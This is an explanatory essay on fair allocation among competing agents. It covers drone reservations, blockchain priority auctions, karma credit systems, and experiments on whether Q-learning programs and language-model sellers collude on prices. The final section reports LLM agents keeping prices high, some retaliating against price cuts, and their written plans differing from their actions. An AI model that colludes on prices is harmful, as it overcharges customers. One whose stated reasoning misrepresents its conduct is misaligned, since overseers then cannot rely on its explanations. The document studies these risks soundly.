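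These remedies also require a decision about what counts as fair. *FairFly* (2020), which plans routes for drone fleets, offers three definitions, including one that favours privileged operators. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* discusses two others. Egalitarian welfare depends only on the worst-off operator, while proportional fairness gives less weight to any single operator and, in its usual form, compares percentage gains and losses. Suppose one schedule is worth 4 to each of two operators, and another is worth 9 to one and 3 to the other. The first is better under egalitarian welfare, because its worst-off operator gets 4 instead of 3, but the second is better under proportional fairness, because switching to it means one operator gains 125% and the other loses only 25%.

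Neither measure accounts for urgency. Unless it counts as a special operation, a flight carrying insulin has the same priority as one carrying pizza. More priority classes would help, but regulators would have to check more claims of urgency unless operators paid for priority instead.

### Why operators follow the rules

In U-space, an identification service reports each drone's position throughout its flight, along with its serial number and its operator's registration number, so a company can't easily pose as ten companies to get around a booking limit. Service providers need a certificate and must handle traffic data without discrimination, which matters when an operator is its own provider. Member states can require a monitoring service that warns nearby operators when a drone strays from its plan.

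Quick detection matters because tightly packed reservations leave little room for error. Dresner and Stone simulated a car stopping dead in a junction with six lanes in each direction. An average of 91 cars crashed when the program kept granting reservations, about three when it stopped, and fewer than two when it also warned every car.

Priority classes also need a reliable way to verify identity, since any car could otherwise claim to be an ambulance. Dresner and Stone suggest secret keys. A public authority can decide which ambulances get a key, but the agents on the message board have no such authority.

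AI agents on the open internet usually lack these safeguards. Many have no registration number that identifies their operator, and one operator can often open many accounts. Agents can reach most resources without going through a certified provider, and no single regulator oversees everywhere they compete. The owner of one server can recreate much of the drone system by verifying operators, limiting their bookings and banning those that cheat. This is much harder across services in different countries, where a banned operator can return under another name.

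Drone operators also have a reason to obey reservations even without a regulator, because an operator who ignores one may lose a drone in a collision. By contrast, an agent that floods a job queue often risks only a rejected request.

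## Auctions for priority, from blockchain bots to AI agents

Drone operators get priority by booking first, while trading bots on blockchains pay for it. The bots belong to rival owners, and each tries to get its transaction processed before the others'.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together, adding new ones in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the largest, can also store and run programs, some of which are exchanges where people trade digital tokens. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied the bots on these exchanges. At the time, operators called miners assembled Ethereum's blocks and could put the transactions in any order.

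### Why order is worth money

In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token cheaply from another trader and sell it to this buyer in a single transaction, so neither trade would go through without the other. The gain was about 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or $267. Only the first such transaction to execute could collect it, and later ones would fail because the offer was gone.

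Bots also profit when two exchanges briefly quote different prices for the same token. Daian and colleagues counted over $6 million in revenue from trades of these kinds by early 2019. This is a minimum, since they covered only some exchanges and only trades that could not lose money.

### Bidding in the open

Each transaction offered a fee for every unit of computing it used, and miners normally put the highest offers first. A bot could replace a waiting transaction with one that offered more, but the most common Ethereum software forwarded the new version only if it raised the price by at least 12.5%. The bots could see each other's bids but couldn't tell when the bidding would end, because blocks arrived at random intervals averaging about 15 seconds.

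Two bots competing for the Free Coin trade sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The next block included their bids from about five seconds in, when one was offering 134.02 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit and the other 133.76. The winner paid about $5. The loser still paid roughly $1.50 for its failed transaction because miners charge for the attempt. Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, apparently without detecting that the auction was over, and raised the price to 66 times the winning bid. At that price, the winner's fee would have been about one ether, more than the trade was worth.

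Losing bidders therefore had costs too, and effort went into making the bots react faster, which created no new opportunities. Daian and colleagues were more worried about the blockchain itself. In one block, a single trade earned 101.6 ether, while the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. A miner could profit by building a rival version of such a block and taking the trade for itself. If enough miners did this, nobody could rely on the blockchain's record of transactions. This danger comes from the value of controlling the order of transactions, so it would exist even without an auction.

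### Cooperating through small raises

When two bots outbid each other, most of the benefit goes to the miner. If they instead take turns raising their own bids by only 12.5%, each bid needs about six raises to double, so the fees stay low for a while. The bot that is ahead when the block arrives wins.

Daian and colleagues show that this arrangement can be stable if each bot punishes the other for breaking it. If one bids too early or raises by too much, the other immediately bids the whole value of the trade, which eliminates the profit. With the delays they measured on Ethereum, neither bot would gain by breaking the arrangement. The bots don't need to exchange messages, because each can tell from the other's bids whether it is keeping to the arrangement.

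Over time, the bots' typical raises settled at about 12.5% or 15%. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move towards cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots cooperated perfectly or used this exact strategy. The evidence is fairly weak, because a purely competitive bot would also make small raises to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible. A bot's response when its rival suddenly bid much higher would be better evidence. Most opportunities attracted only one bidder, which could be because the bots' owners had a private deal or because nobody else noticed.

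Sealed bids prevent this kind of turn-taking within an auction because no bidder can see the others' offers until it ends. Daian and colleagues calculate that if two bots each made one sealed bid and the winner paid its bid, both would offer nearly the full value of the trade. They expected sealed bids to become normal on proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants often know in advance who will produce the next block and roughly when. Bidders can then send their offers to that producer privately.

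### A sealed auction with bids of 10, 7 and 4

If the winner pays its own bid, each agent has to guess what the others will offer. An agent that values a slot at 10 and expects the next-highest bid to be 7 will want to bid just over 7, and may lose the slot if it guesses wrong. A second-price auction removes this problem because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three agents value a slot at 10, 7 and 4, and bid those amounts. The first agent wins and pays the second-highest bid, 7. It would have paid the same with any other bid above 7, and would have lost the slot with a bid below 7. The second agent could win by bidding 11, but it would then pay 10 for a slot it values at 7. An agent acting alone therefore does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it, whatever the others do, provided it knows that value.

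Suppose the first two agents collude. The second stays out, the first still bids 10, and the price falls to 4. The same agent gets the slot, but the seller receives 3 less, which the two agents can share. If all three collude, the price falls to the reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept.

The second-price rule encourages agents acting alone to bid honestly, but it also means that colluding agents hardly need to trust each other. If the second agent breaks its promise, the first agent's bid is still 10, so the second can't win without paying more than the slot is worth to it. Collusion is riskier when the winner pays its own bid. To benefit, the first agent would have to lower its bid to just above 4, and the second could then bid 5 and take a slot worth 7 to it.

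### Arbitrum's fast lane

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has sold priority through a sealed second-price auction since April 2025. One computer, the sequencer, orders transactions first come, first served, which favors firms with fast connections. Under a system called Timeboost, Arbitrum sells a fast lane for one minute at a time. Bidders have 45 seconds to bid on each minute. The winner's transactions go straight through during the minute they bought, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds.

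*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) analyses 494,608 of these auctions, using data that now run to April 2026. The auctions raised about $7.1 million for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. Three bidders won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that buys the fast lane and resells access to it. The two trading firms mainly use the lane to profit from brief price differences between Arbitrum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges.

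An auction is supposed to give the lane to whoever will pay most for it, so this concentration isn't necessarily a fault. But it means the price depends on few bidders. The average auction received 2.43 bids, so if one major bidder withdrew, there was often nobody else to push up the price.

Arbitrum also hoped the auction would reduce spam from bots that send many transactions so that one might succeed. About 30% of fast-lane transactions still failed, but the failure rate across the whole network fell from 13.8% before the auction to 12.6% afterwards, so the auction may have helped a little. A minute seems longer than most winners needed, because on average they used the lane in only 11% of the blocks in the time they bought.

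### Two rivals stop bidding against each other

In February 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped competing in the auction and began buying access through Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, divide what happened into four periods:

| Period | Reserve price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 ether | Wintermute and Selini won 98% of the auctions |
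| 12–18 February | 0.001 ether | Kairos won 99.6%, usually for little more than the reserve price |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 ether | Only 194 auctions received any bids |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 ether | All three usually bid, but Kairos won 78% and the other two mostly bid low |

The price paid fell from 62.7% of the highest bid in the first period to 14.8% in the last. This drop overstates Arbitrum's loss, because Kairos was also bidding much more than before. Auction payments fell from 12.5% to 6.7% of the two firms' estimated fast-lane profits.

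The two firms had a legitimate reason to use a reseller. A bidder in the main auction has to buy a minute of access before knowing what opportunities will arise, and Öz and colleagues found only a modest correlation between bids and profits in individual minutes. Kairos sells access one transaction at a time, so a trader knows much more about what it is buying.

Öz and colleagues conclude, however, that weaker competition explains most of the change. If the main reason were more efficient use of the lane, we would expect a wider range of traders to use it and total profits to rise. Instead, the same two firms continued to dominate and their combined profits stayed about the same, while the auction's share of those profits fell. The researchers found no explicit agreement, but the firms could have stopped bidding against each other without communicating, by buying from the same middleman.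 The firms' payments to Kairos are private, so it is unclear whether they or Kairos kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

A single outsider was able to push up the low price. From 12 to 18 February, Kairos usually bid exactly 0.004 ether. On the evening of 17 February, an unidentified bidder joined and soon began offering 0.00397 ether in every round, just under Kairos's bid. It won about 1% of the auctions it entered but set the price in 96% of them, so Kairos paid far more. Anyone can do this in a second-price auction if they know roughly what the winner will bid and accept the risk of occasionally winning.

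### Making collusion less profitable

A higher reserve price limits how much colluding bidders can save. In the earlier example, with bids of 10, 7 and 4, a reserve price of 6 would make the first agent pay at least 6 even if the other two stayed out. But a reserve price of 11 would leave the slot unsold.

Arbitrum had the second problem. Its new reserve price of 0.0075 ether equalled Wintermute's median bid from earlier in the month, so many auctions would probably have failed even without collusion. But the lane went unsold in about 98% of the week's roughly 10,000 rounds, far more than expected from Wintermute's earlier bids. The firms may have been holding out for a lower price, but the market was also calmer, which made the lane less valuable.

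Öz and colleagues suggest a reserve price that changes with the market:

reserve price = *c*σ²

Here σ measures how much the price of ether has recently fluctuated, and *c* is a constant based on past bids. When σ doubles, the reserve price quadruples, because in theory the traders' profits grow with the square of σ. Applied to bids from August 2025 to January 2026, this rule would have raised at least 80% of what Arbitrum would have received if every winner had paid its full bid. However, the firms were still competing during those months, so the calculation doesn't show how they would respond to the rule if they wanted to keep prices low.

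The other suggestion is to make winners pay their own bids, which removes the protection that a second-price auction gives colluding bidders. Those bidders could still punish a cheat in later auctions, and Arbitrum makes this easier by publishing past bids. Publishing the bids a few months later would still help researchers but make it harder for colluding bidders to catch a cheat quickly.

### Giving everyone the same budget

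Even without collusion, an auction favours the rich. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents can spend on computing power, access to data or priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power. He considered the result fair if nobody would rather have what someone else ended up with, including any unspent money.

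Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 credits each and there is one priority slot. The slot is worth 8 credits to Ana and 5 to Ben, and their agents bid those amounts in a second-price auction. Ana wins and pays 5, which leaves her with the slot and 5 credits, while Ben still has 10 credits. Ben values Ana's slot and credits at 5 + 5 = 10, the same as what he has, so he has no reason to envy her. Ana values her slot and credits at 8 + 5 = 13, more than Ben's 10 credits, so she doesn't envy him either.

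Equal budgets don't help much if the agents differ in ability, and a rich user who can't buy more credits may still be able to buy a better agent. Suppose the slot is really worth 9 credits to Ben, but his agent misjudges his needs and bids 5. Ana gets the slot as before, and Ben now values her result at 9 + 5 = 14, while he has only 10. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and cite evidence that more capable AI assistants already negotiate better deals for their users.

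A second-price auction reduces this advantage because an agent doesn't have to predict its rivals' bids, though it still has to identify what its user needs. The fairest arrangement may be for everyone to use the same bidding program and tell it how important each task is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents get extra approval before making high bids, which would also give users a chance to correct serious mistakes. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need another way to get access.

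An agent can also earn credits by giving way. In another example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives it up in return for credits, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user.

### Earning priority by giving way

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes an economy built on such exchanges. Users repeatedly compete in pairs for something only one of them can have, such as the right to cross a junction first. Each user has a balance of karma points and makes a sealed bid, which can't exceed that balance. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid either to the user that gives way or into a shared pool. A coin toss settles ties.

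Suppose a trading firm and a small charity share a computer that can run one job each night. The firm would pay $50 for any night. The charity would pay $5 on the first two nights and $30, all the money it has, on the third, when it must finish a grant application. In an ordinary auction, the firm wins all three nights. With karma, each starts with 6 points, and the winner pays its bid to the loser:

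| Night | Firm's bid | Charity's bid | Who runs its job | Firm's karma afterwards | Charity's karma afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Firm | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Firm | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Charity | 5 | 7 |

The charity loses the first two nights, when it can easily wait, and wins the third, which matters most to it. The firm bids everything it has left on the third night, but it can't use dollars to bid more. Since the charity always bids at least 1, the firm could have competed for the third night only by giving up an earlier one.

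A user with the smaller karma balance can still win by bidding more. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a car on an urgent trip bids 6 points and goes ahead of another that has 9 points but bids only 3. The second car is saving its karma for a trip that matters more.

In simulations, Elokda and colleagues found that karma gave priority to the more urgent user nearly as well as an all-knowing dictator would. But the simulated users bid as well as possible, and in the main example they often knew about urgent trips in advance. A less capable agent might spend too much on ordinary days or save points that it never needs. Honest bidding isn't necessarily the best strategy, because the value of a point depends on the user's balance and future needs. Food banks in the United States provide some evidence that people can manage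 this in practice. They receive shares that they use to bid for donated food, and Elokda and colleagues report that the system is widely seen as a success.

Karma works best when all users have urgent jobs about equally often. It helps each user save points for their own most urgent jobs, but doesn't show whose need is greater overall. A hospital with an urgent job every night would soon run out of points, while a hobbyist could save up and outbid it. The owner could give the hospital more points, but would then have to judge who deserves them, much as aviation regulators decide which flights count as special operations.

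Users could also buy priority from each other with ordinary money. The firm might secretly offer the charity $40 to bid nothing on the third night. The charity might gladly accept, but priority would again go to whoever could pay. Tomašev and colleagues want oversight of any exchange between agents' credits and ordinary money. That may work for a public exchange, but a private payment between two users would be very hard to detect.

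### Opening extra accounts

Equal budgets and karma both depend on knowing who each user is. Suppose 100 people receive 10 credits each, and one of them opens nine extra accounts. That person now has 100 of the 1,090 credits, or about 9% instead of 1%.

New accounts could start with no points, but this wouldn't fully solve the problem in a karma system. If winners give points to losers, an account can enter contests for things its owner doesn't need, bid zero and gain points by losing. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a version in which the system redistributes the points winners give up among the users, so that the average balance stays constant. If it divides them equally, an account can gain points without taking part.

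Ordinary money is safer in this respect, because opening ten accounts doesn't make anyone richer. In a second-price auction for a single slot, extra bids from the same owner can only raise the price the owner pays. This advantage disappears if the seller tries to protect smaller bidders. Messias and Ferreira Torres consider limiting how often anyone can win Arbitrum's fast lane, but point out that a large firm could avoid the limit by bidding under several names. Identity checks or deposits would make this harder but would also make the auction less open.

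There is therefore a trade-off between limiting the advantage of wealth and preventing users from gaining priority through false identities. Inside a company or university, where a server's owner already knows every user, equal budgets or karma seem clearly better than charging money. On the open internet, they could easily be worse unless agents are reliably registered, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

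### Colluding with credits and karma

Replacing money with credits doesn't remove the incentive to collude. If the bids of 10, 7 and 4 are in credits, the first two agents can still reduce the price from 7 to 4 and use the savings to outbid other users later.

With karma, the danger of collusion depends on who receives the payment. Suppose two agents in a group of 100 agree to bid zero whenever they meet, and that one of them would otherwise have won with a bid of 5. If the winner pays the loser, the agreement saves the pair nothing, because the 5 points would have stayed with them anyway. If the payment goes into a pool that all 100 agents share equally, the pair would get back only 0.1 points, so colluding saves them 4.9 points, which they can use in bids against the other agents.

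However, Elokda and colleagues found that sharing the payments can make the system fairer and more efficient. Agents have few chances to collude in their model because it matches anonymous users at random from a large population. On a small server, the same few agents may compete every night and quickly learn which others will give way. The owner could hide the bidders' names and match them at random, but this would help only if the agents had no other way to recognise each other.

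## Two language-model sellers in a repeated pricing game

Sellers collude by keeping prices high. Two shops with similar goods both do well if both charge a lot, but each can do better by slightly undercutting the other. If they set prices repeatedly, fear of retaliation may keep both prices high even if the shops never communicate, much as it kept bids low at the loading bay.

Researchers have tested whether AI agents collude, first with simple learning programs and then with language models. Both often end up charging high prices. It is less clear whether the threat of retaliation keeps those prices high, and without that threat many economists would not call the result collusion.

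### Competitive and monopoly prices

Most of these experiments use a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two sellers, A and B, choose their prices at the same time in every period. Each unit costs $1 to make (the currency doesn't matter). To find A's share of the potential customers, let *x*_A = e^((2 − *p*_A)/0.25), where *p*_A is A's price, and define *x*_B in the same way. Then

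*q*_A = *x*_A / (*x*_A + *x*_B + 1)

The 2 is the quality of the product, and the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither seller. The 0.25 measures how different the two products are. If it were smaller, more customers would switch over a small difference in price.

A's profit per potential customer is (*p*_A − 1)*q*_A. A higher price earns more from each sale but loses some sales. For a seller acting alone, the two effects balance when

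*p*_A − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − *q*_A)

If both sellers follow this rule, each charges $1.473 and serves 47.1% of customers, since 0.25/(1 − 0.471) is about 0.473. This is the competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products wouldn't mind customers switching between them, so the combined share *q*_A + *q*_B replaces *q*_A in the formula. The price is then $1.925, and 36.5% of customers buy each product.

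If B charges the monopoly price, the first rule gives A's most profitable undercut, which is $1.66:

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | $1.473 | $0.223 | $0.223 |
| Joint monopoly | $1.925 | $1.925 | $0.337 | $0.337 |
| A undercuts | $1.66 | $1.925 | $0.412 | $0.201 |

### When a high price can last

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price, and each will switch to the competitive price forever if the other undercuts. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next period's profit, so that with δ = 0.9 a dollar next period counts as 90 cents now. Write *M* for the monopoly profit, *D* for the profit from undercutting and *C* for the competitive profit. Keeping the high price is worth *M*/(1 − δ) in total, while undercutting is worth *D* + δ*C*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

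δ ≥ (*D* − *M*) / (*D* − *C*) = 0.074 / 0.189 ≈ 0.39

A seller that undercuts gains 7.4 cents once and then loses 11.5 cents in every later period, so only a very impatient seller would do it. Even if the punishment is a single period of competition before both sellers return to the monopoly price, the threat still deters undercutting when δ is at least 0.65.

A firm that changes its prices weekly and discounts the future at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.999, so impatience rarely prevents collusion. The sellers also need to see each other's prices and respond quickly, because a cut that goes unanswered for several periods earns the extra 7.4 cents in each of them. Finally, there can't be a last period that both sellers know about. Nobody can punish a cut in the last period, so both would undercut then. They would therefore have nothing to lose by undercutting in the period before, and the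 same applies to every earlier period.

High prices can last if the condition holds, but the sellers won't necessarily reach them. Charging $1.473 forever is just as stable, and so are many prices in between. Two sellers that can't talk have to arrive at the same high price, and only experiments can show whether AI agents do.

### Placing results between the two benchmarks

Researchers usually report where the sellers' average profit falls between competition and monopoly:

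profit index = (average profit − *C*) / (*M* − *C*)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under joint monopoly. For example, an average profit of $0.28 gives (0.28 − 0.223)/0.115, or about 0.5. A price index applies the same formula to prices.

The price index and the profit index can differ a lot. If both sellers charge $1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is 0.87, because profit changes slowly near its peak. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while profits fall. If both sellers charge more than about $2.35, they earn less than they would under competition, so the profit index is negative. A price index well above 1 is therefore more a sign of poor pricing than of successful collusion.

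### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores. There is one score for each price it could charge after each pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, and so 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

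new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next period)

Here α is the learning rate. The version that later researchers copied set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95. If the old score is 5, the profit is 0.30 and the best score available next is 6, the new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.70), or 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, and the random picks become less frequent over time.

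The programs had no information about the market or each other and no instructions to collude. In 1,000 sessions, they typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. Their profit index was 0.85. Adding sellers reduced the index, but prices remained substantially above the competitive level with three or four sellers.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few periods both returned to their earlier prices. This test is central to their argument because they don't regard high prices alone as proof of collusion. They point to an earlier simulation in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than programs that could in principle collude. Programs without memory can't punish a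 rival for an earlier price cut, so their high prices were probably a failure to learn.

The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which limits their practical importance. At one price a day, 300,000 periods would take over 800 years, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Two GPT-4 sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same game for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn, since the model otherwise retains nothing between turns. The researchers didn't give the agents the demand formula or tell them that their rival was an AI system.

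Both prompts in the main experiment made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also included an instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that the agent would typically sell more by undercutting its competitor.

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. With the second prompt, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was $0.286, a profit index of about 0.55.

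A few words that no regulator would object to had a large effect. The reminder about lower prices didn't tell the agents anything new, because agents with the first prompt answered correctly when the researchers asked them about it. Asking an agent whether it will collude isn't much use, since ChatGPT said it would not when Fish and colleagues asked it.

A third prompt told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price was $1.685, almost the same as with the second prompt. One reason may be that agents can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to collude. An agent with a δ of 0.9 has that preference, and its δ is far above the 0.39 that collusion requires. The instruction may also have had the opposite of its intended effect, because plans written with the third prompt were 1.7 times as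 likely to mention price wars as plans written with the second. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future makes the model think about it more.

Wording also mattered when the agents were buyers. In one set of auctions, two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the seller lost almost a quarter of that value. Agents reminded that high bids win more often each earned 0.6%.

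### What the agents wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' plans, which contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which led to higher prices.

The text a model writes may have little to do with how it acts, so the researchers tested the connection. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 3.9 cents higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents.

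Both figures may partly reflect the loss of the agent's insights, which could itself change the agent's price. But the researchers erased the insights in both tests, and the prices still moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. The effect is modest compared with a monopoly markup of 92 cents, and explicit worries about price wars were rare, at about one sentence in 370. These worries probably contributed to the high prices, but they seem unlikely to have been the main cause.

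The researchers also checked whether agents responded to each other's prices. With the first prompt, a price 10 cents lower from one seller was associated with a price about 1 cent lower from the other in the next period. With the second prompt, the figure was only 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, which was stronger under the first prompt, where prices were also higher.

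That reading is generous, because a seller with no intention of punishing its rival would also lower its price after the rival did, since its most profitable price would now be lower. In this game, such a seller would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of roughly 3 to 4 cents, well over the 1 cent that Fish and colleagues observed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the observed one comes from ordinary price movements and the larger one from theory, but they give little sign of a serious threat.

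### Forcing a seller to cheat

A better test is to make one agent undercut and see how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs. Tran and Yu (2026) do this for language models in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copy a running market, including each agent's history, notes and random draws. They then lower one agent's price for a single period in one copy and leave the other copy unchanged. Any later difference between the copies comes from the price cut, except for some random variation in the models they could access only through OpenAI's servers.

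Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63. If the rival also drops to $1.63 in the next period but stays at $1.81 in the untouched copy, it has fully matched the cut and its response is 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit has a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu classify an agent as punishing if its response is above that baseline and undercutting it is unprofitable. To check the method, they instructed one model to punish, and the test detected the punishment.

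They applied the test to Q-learning programs, to small language models that they trained in the game, and to language models that had only a prompt. Some of the results were:

| Seller | Profit index | Response to a cut | Did undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Small model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
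| Small model trained against a rival that cheats | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

Tran and Yu prompted thirteen models, some in this game and some in a simulated financial market. Of the nine that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished. In the financial market, no model punished unless instructed to.

Many of the other models seemed not to understand the market. If costs and customers' budgets are all ten times as large, a sensible seller multiplies its price by ten and the price index stays the same. Tran and Yu tested six open models this way, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the index changed in six of the seven cases. The models apparently chose numbers that looked reasonable. Some happened to be high, and an observer who saw only the prices could mistake them for a cartel's.

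GPT-5.2, the only prompted model that retaliated, matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But it was not very good at keeping prices high. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Its profits also varied too much to show whether undercutting it was profitable.

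These results also weaken the earlier evidence about GPT-4. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current period, so it had no reason to punish its rival. Its prices still followed its rival's, with a coefficient of 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4 with the first prompt. Open models also wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but didn't retaliate, so what they wrote was a poor guide to what they did. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so nobody has shown by this method whether a threat of retaliation supported its original high prices.

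### The same price with and without a threat

The trained models are the clearest example of why the test matters. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. They varied only the rival it trained against.

One version of the model played against itself and learned to charge about 50 cents more than its cost whatever the other seller did, which is close to competitive pricing. A second version faced a rival that always copied its last price. It learned that charging low prices would hurt it later, so it kept its price high. A third faced a rival that often cut its price by 10 to 25%, and learned to match the cuts.

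Tran and Yu then paired each of the second and third versions with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged $2, twice their cost, and earned about 50% more than under competition. The second version had learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, but not to punish cuts itself. Neither seller in its pair responded to a cut, so a single 10% cut gained 39% of a period's competitive profit. In the third version's pair, the other seller matched the cut and the price stayed low for some time, so the same cut lost money.

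Customers pay $2 either way, but the unprotected pair would probably keep that price only until one operator tried a lower one. That operator would make money from the cut and have every reason to continue. If an operator in the other pair tried a lower price for a day, its profits would fall and it would go back to $2.

Even the enforced version was fragile, appearing in only four of nine training runs. Since $2 is above the monopoly price, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. A costly price war would have stopped the cheating rival, but none of the models discovered that strategy on their own. Matching a cut only requires copying a number from the prompt, while a price war requires producing a new one. In about 40,000 responses to cheating, each run tried a price war between 5 and 23 times, too rarely to learn that it was profitable.

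When Tran and Yu forced price wars into one in ten of the model's responses during training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly in the situations where they had been forced. This suggests that training can teach a model to enforce collusion with price wars, though perhaps not easily. The models were small and trained only briefly, so larger ones may well find strategies that these missed.

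### A threat that stops only simple cuts

Q-learning programs pass Tran and Yu's test, but another audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, disputes that the programs have learned to punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same game, then switched the learning off. They agree that a one-period price cut usually doesn't pay, and it didn't in 92% of their pairs.

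They then calculated the best plan against each program, over as many periods as needed. This plan increased profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained longer, until the programs' choices had settled, the gain was still 10.4%. The programs missed these plans because they had gradually stopped experimenting.

The programs also responded to price increases much as they did to undercutting. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In another test, the programs faced an opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price permanently, which is the threat in the calculation above. With a δ of 0.95, the programs should have cooperated, but 77% of them undercut the opponent within four periods.

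When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop when they let programs keep learning with a new partner. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

A program that cuts its price after any disturbance can still make a simple undercut unprofitable, so the indiscriminate response is a weaker objection than it seems. The 17.5% is a more serious objection, because a threat that a rival can profitably defy isn't enough to sustain collusion in the economists' sense. But the best plan requires knowing the other program's entire table, and it assumes that the other program never learns. Few competitors would be in that position. The programs may therefore deter a rival that makes an occasional cut, but not one that studies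 them carefully.

The audit raises another doubt about how well the original result applies to real markets. With the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. A shop that prices in whole cents would have 55 options in the sellers' range of $1.43 to $1.97.

### Do newer models compete harder?

If high prices are partly a mistake, better models might charge them less often. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a blog post from the consultancy Keystone, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-4o and o3-mini, using the first prompt and 3,000 periods instead of 300. They ran each model eight times and report that prices converged to the competitive level. They conclude that more advanced models, especially those that reason better, are less likely to charge high prices.

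The post is weak evidence for this. It presents its results mostly as graphs and acknowledges that the experiment was small. GPT-4o sometimes failed to reach the competitive price even after 3,000 periods. As a monopolist, it found the best price in only a third of its runs. Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it was the best at this simpler task, and we can't learn much about whether capable sellers compete from a model that fails at it.

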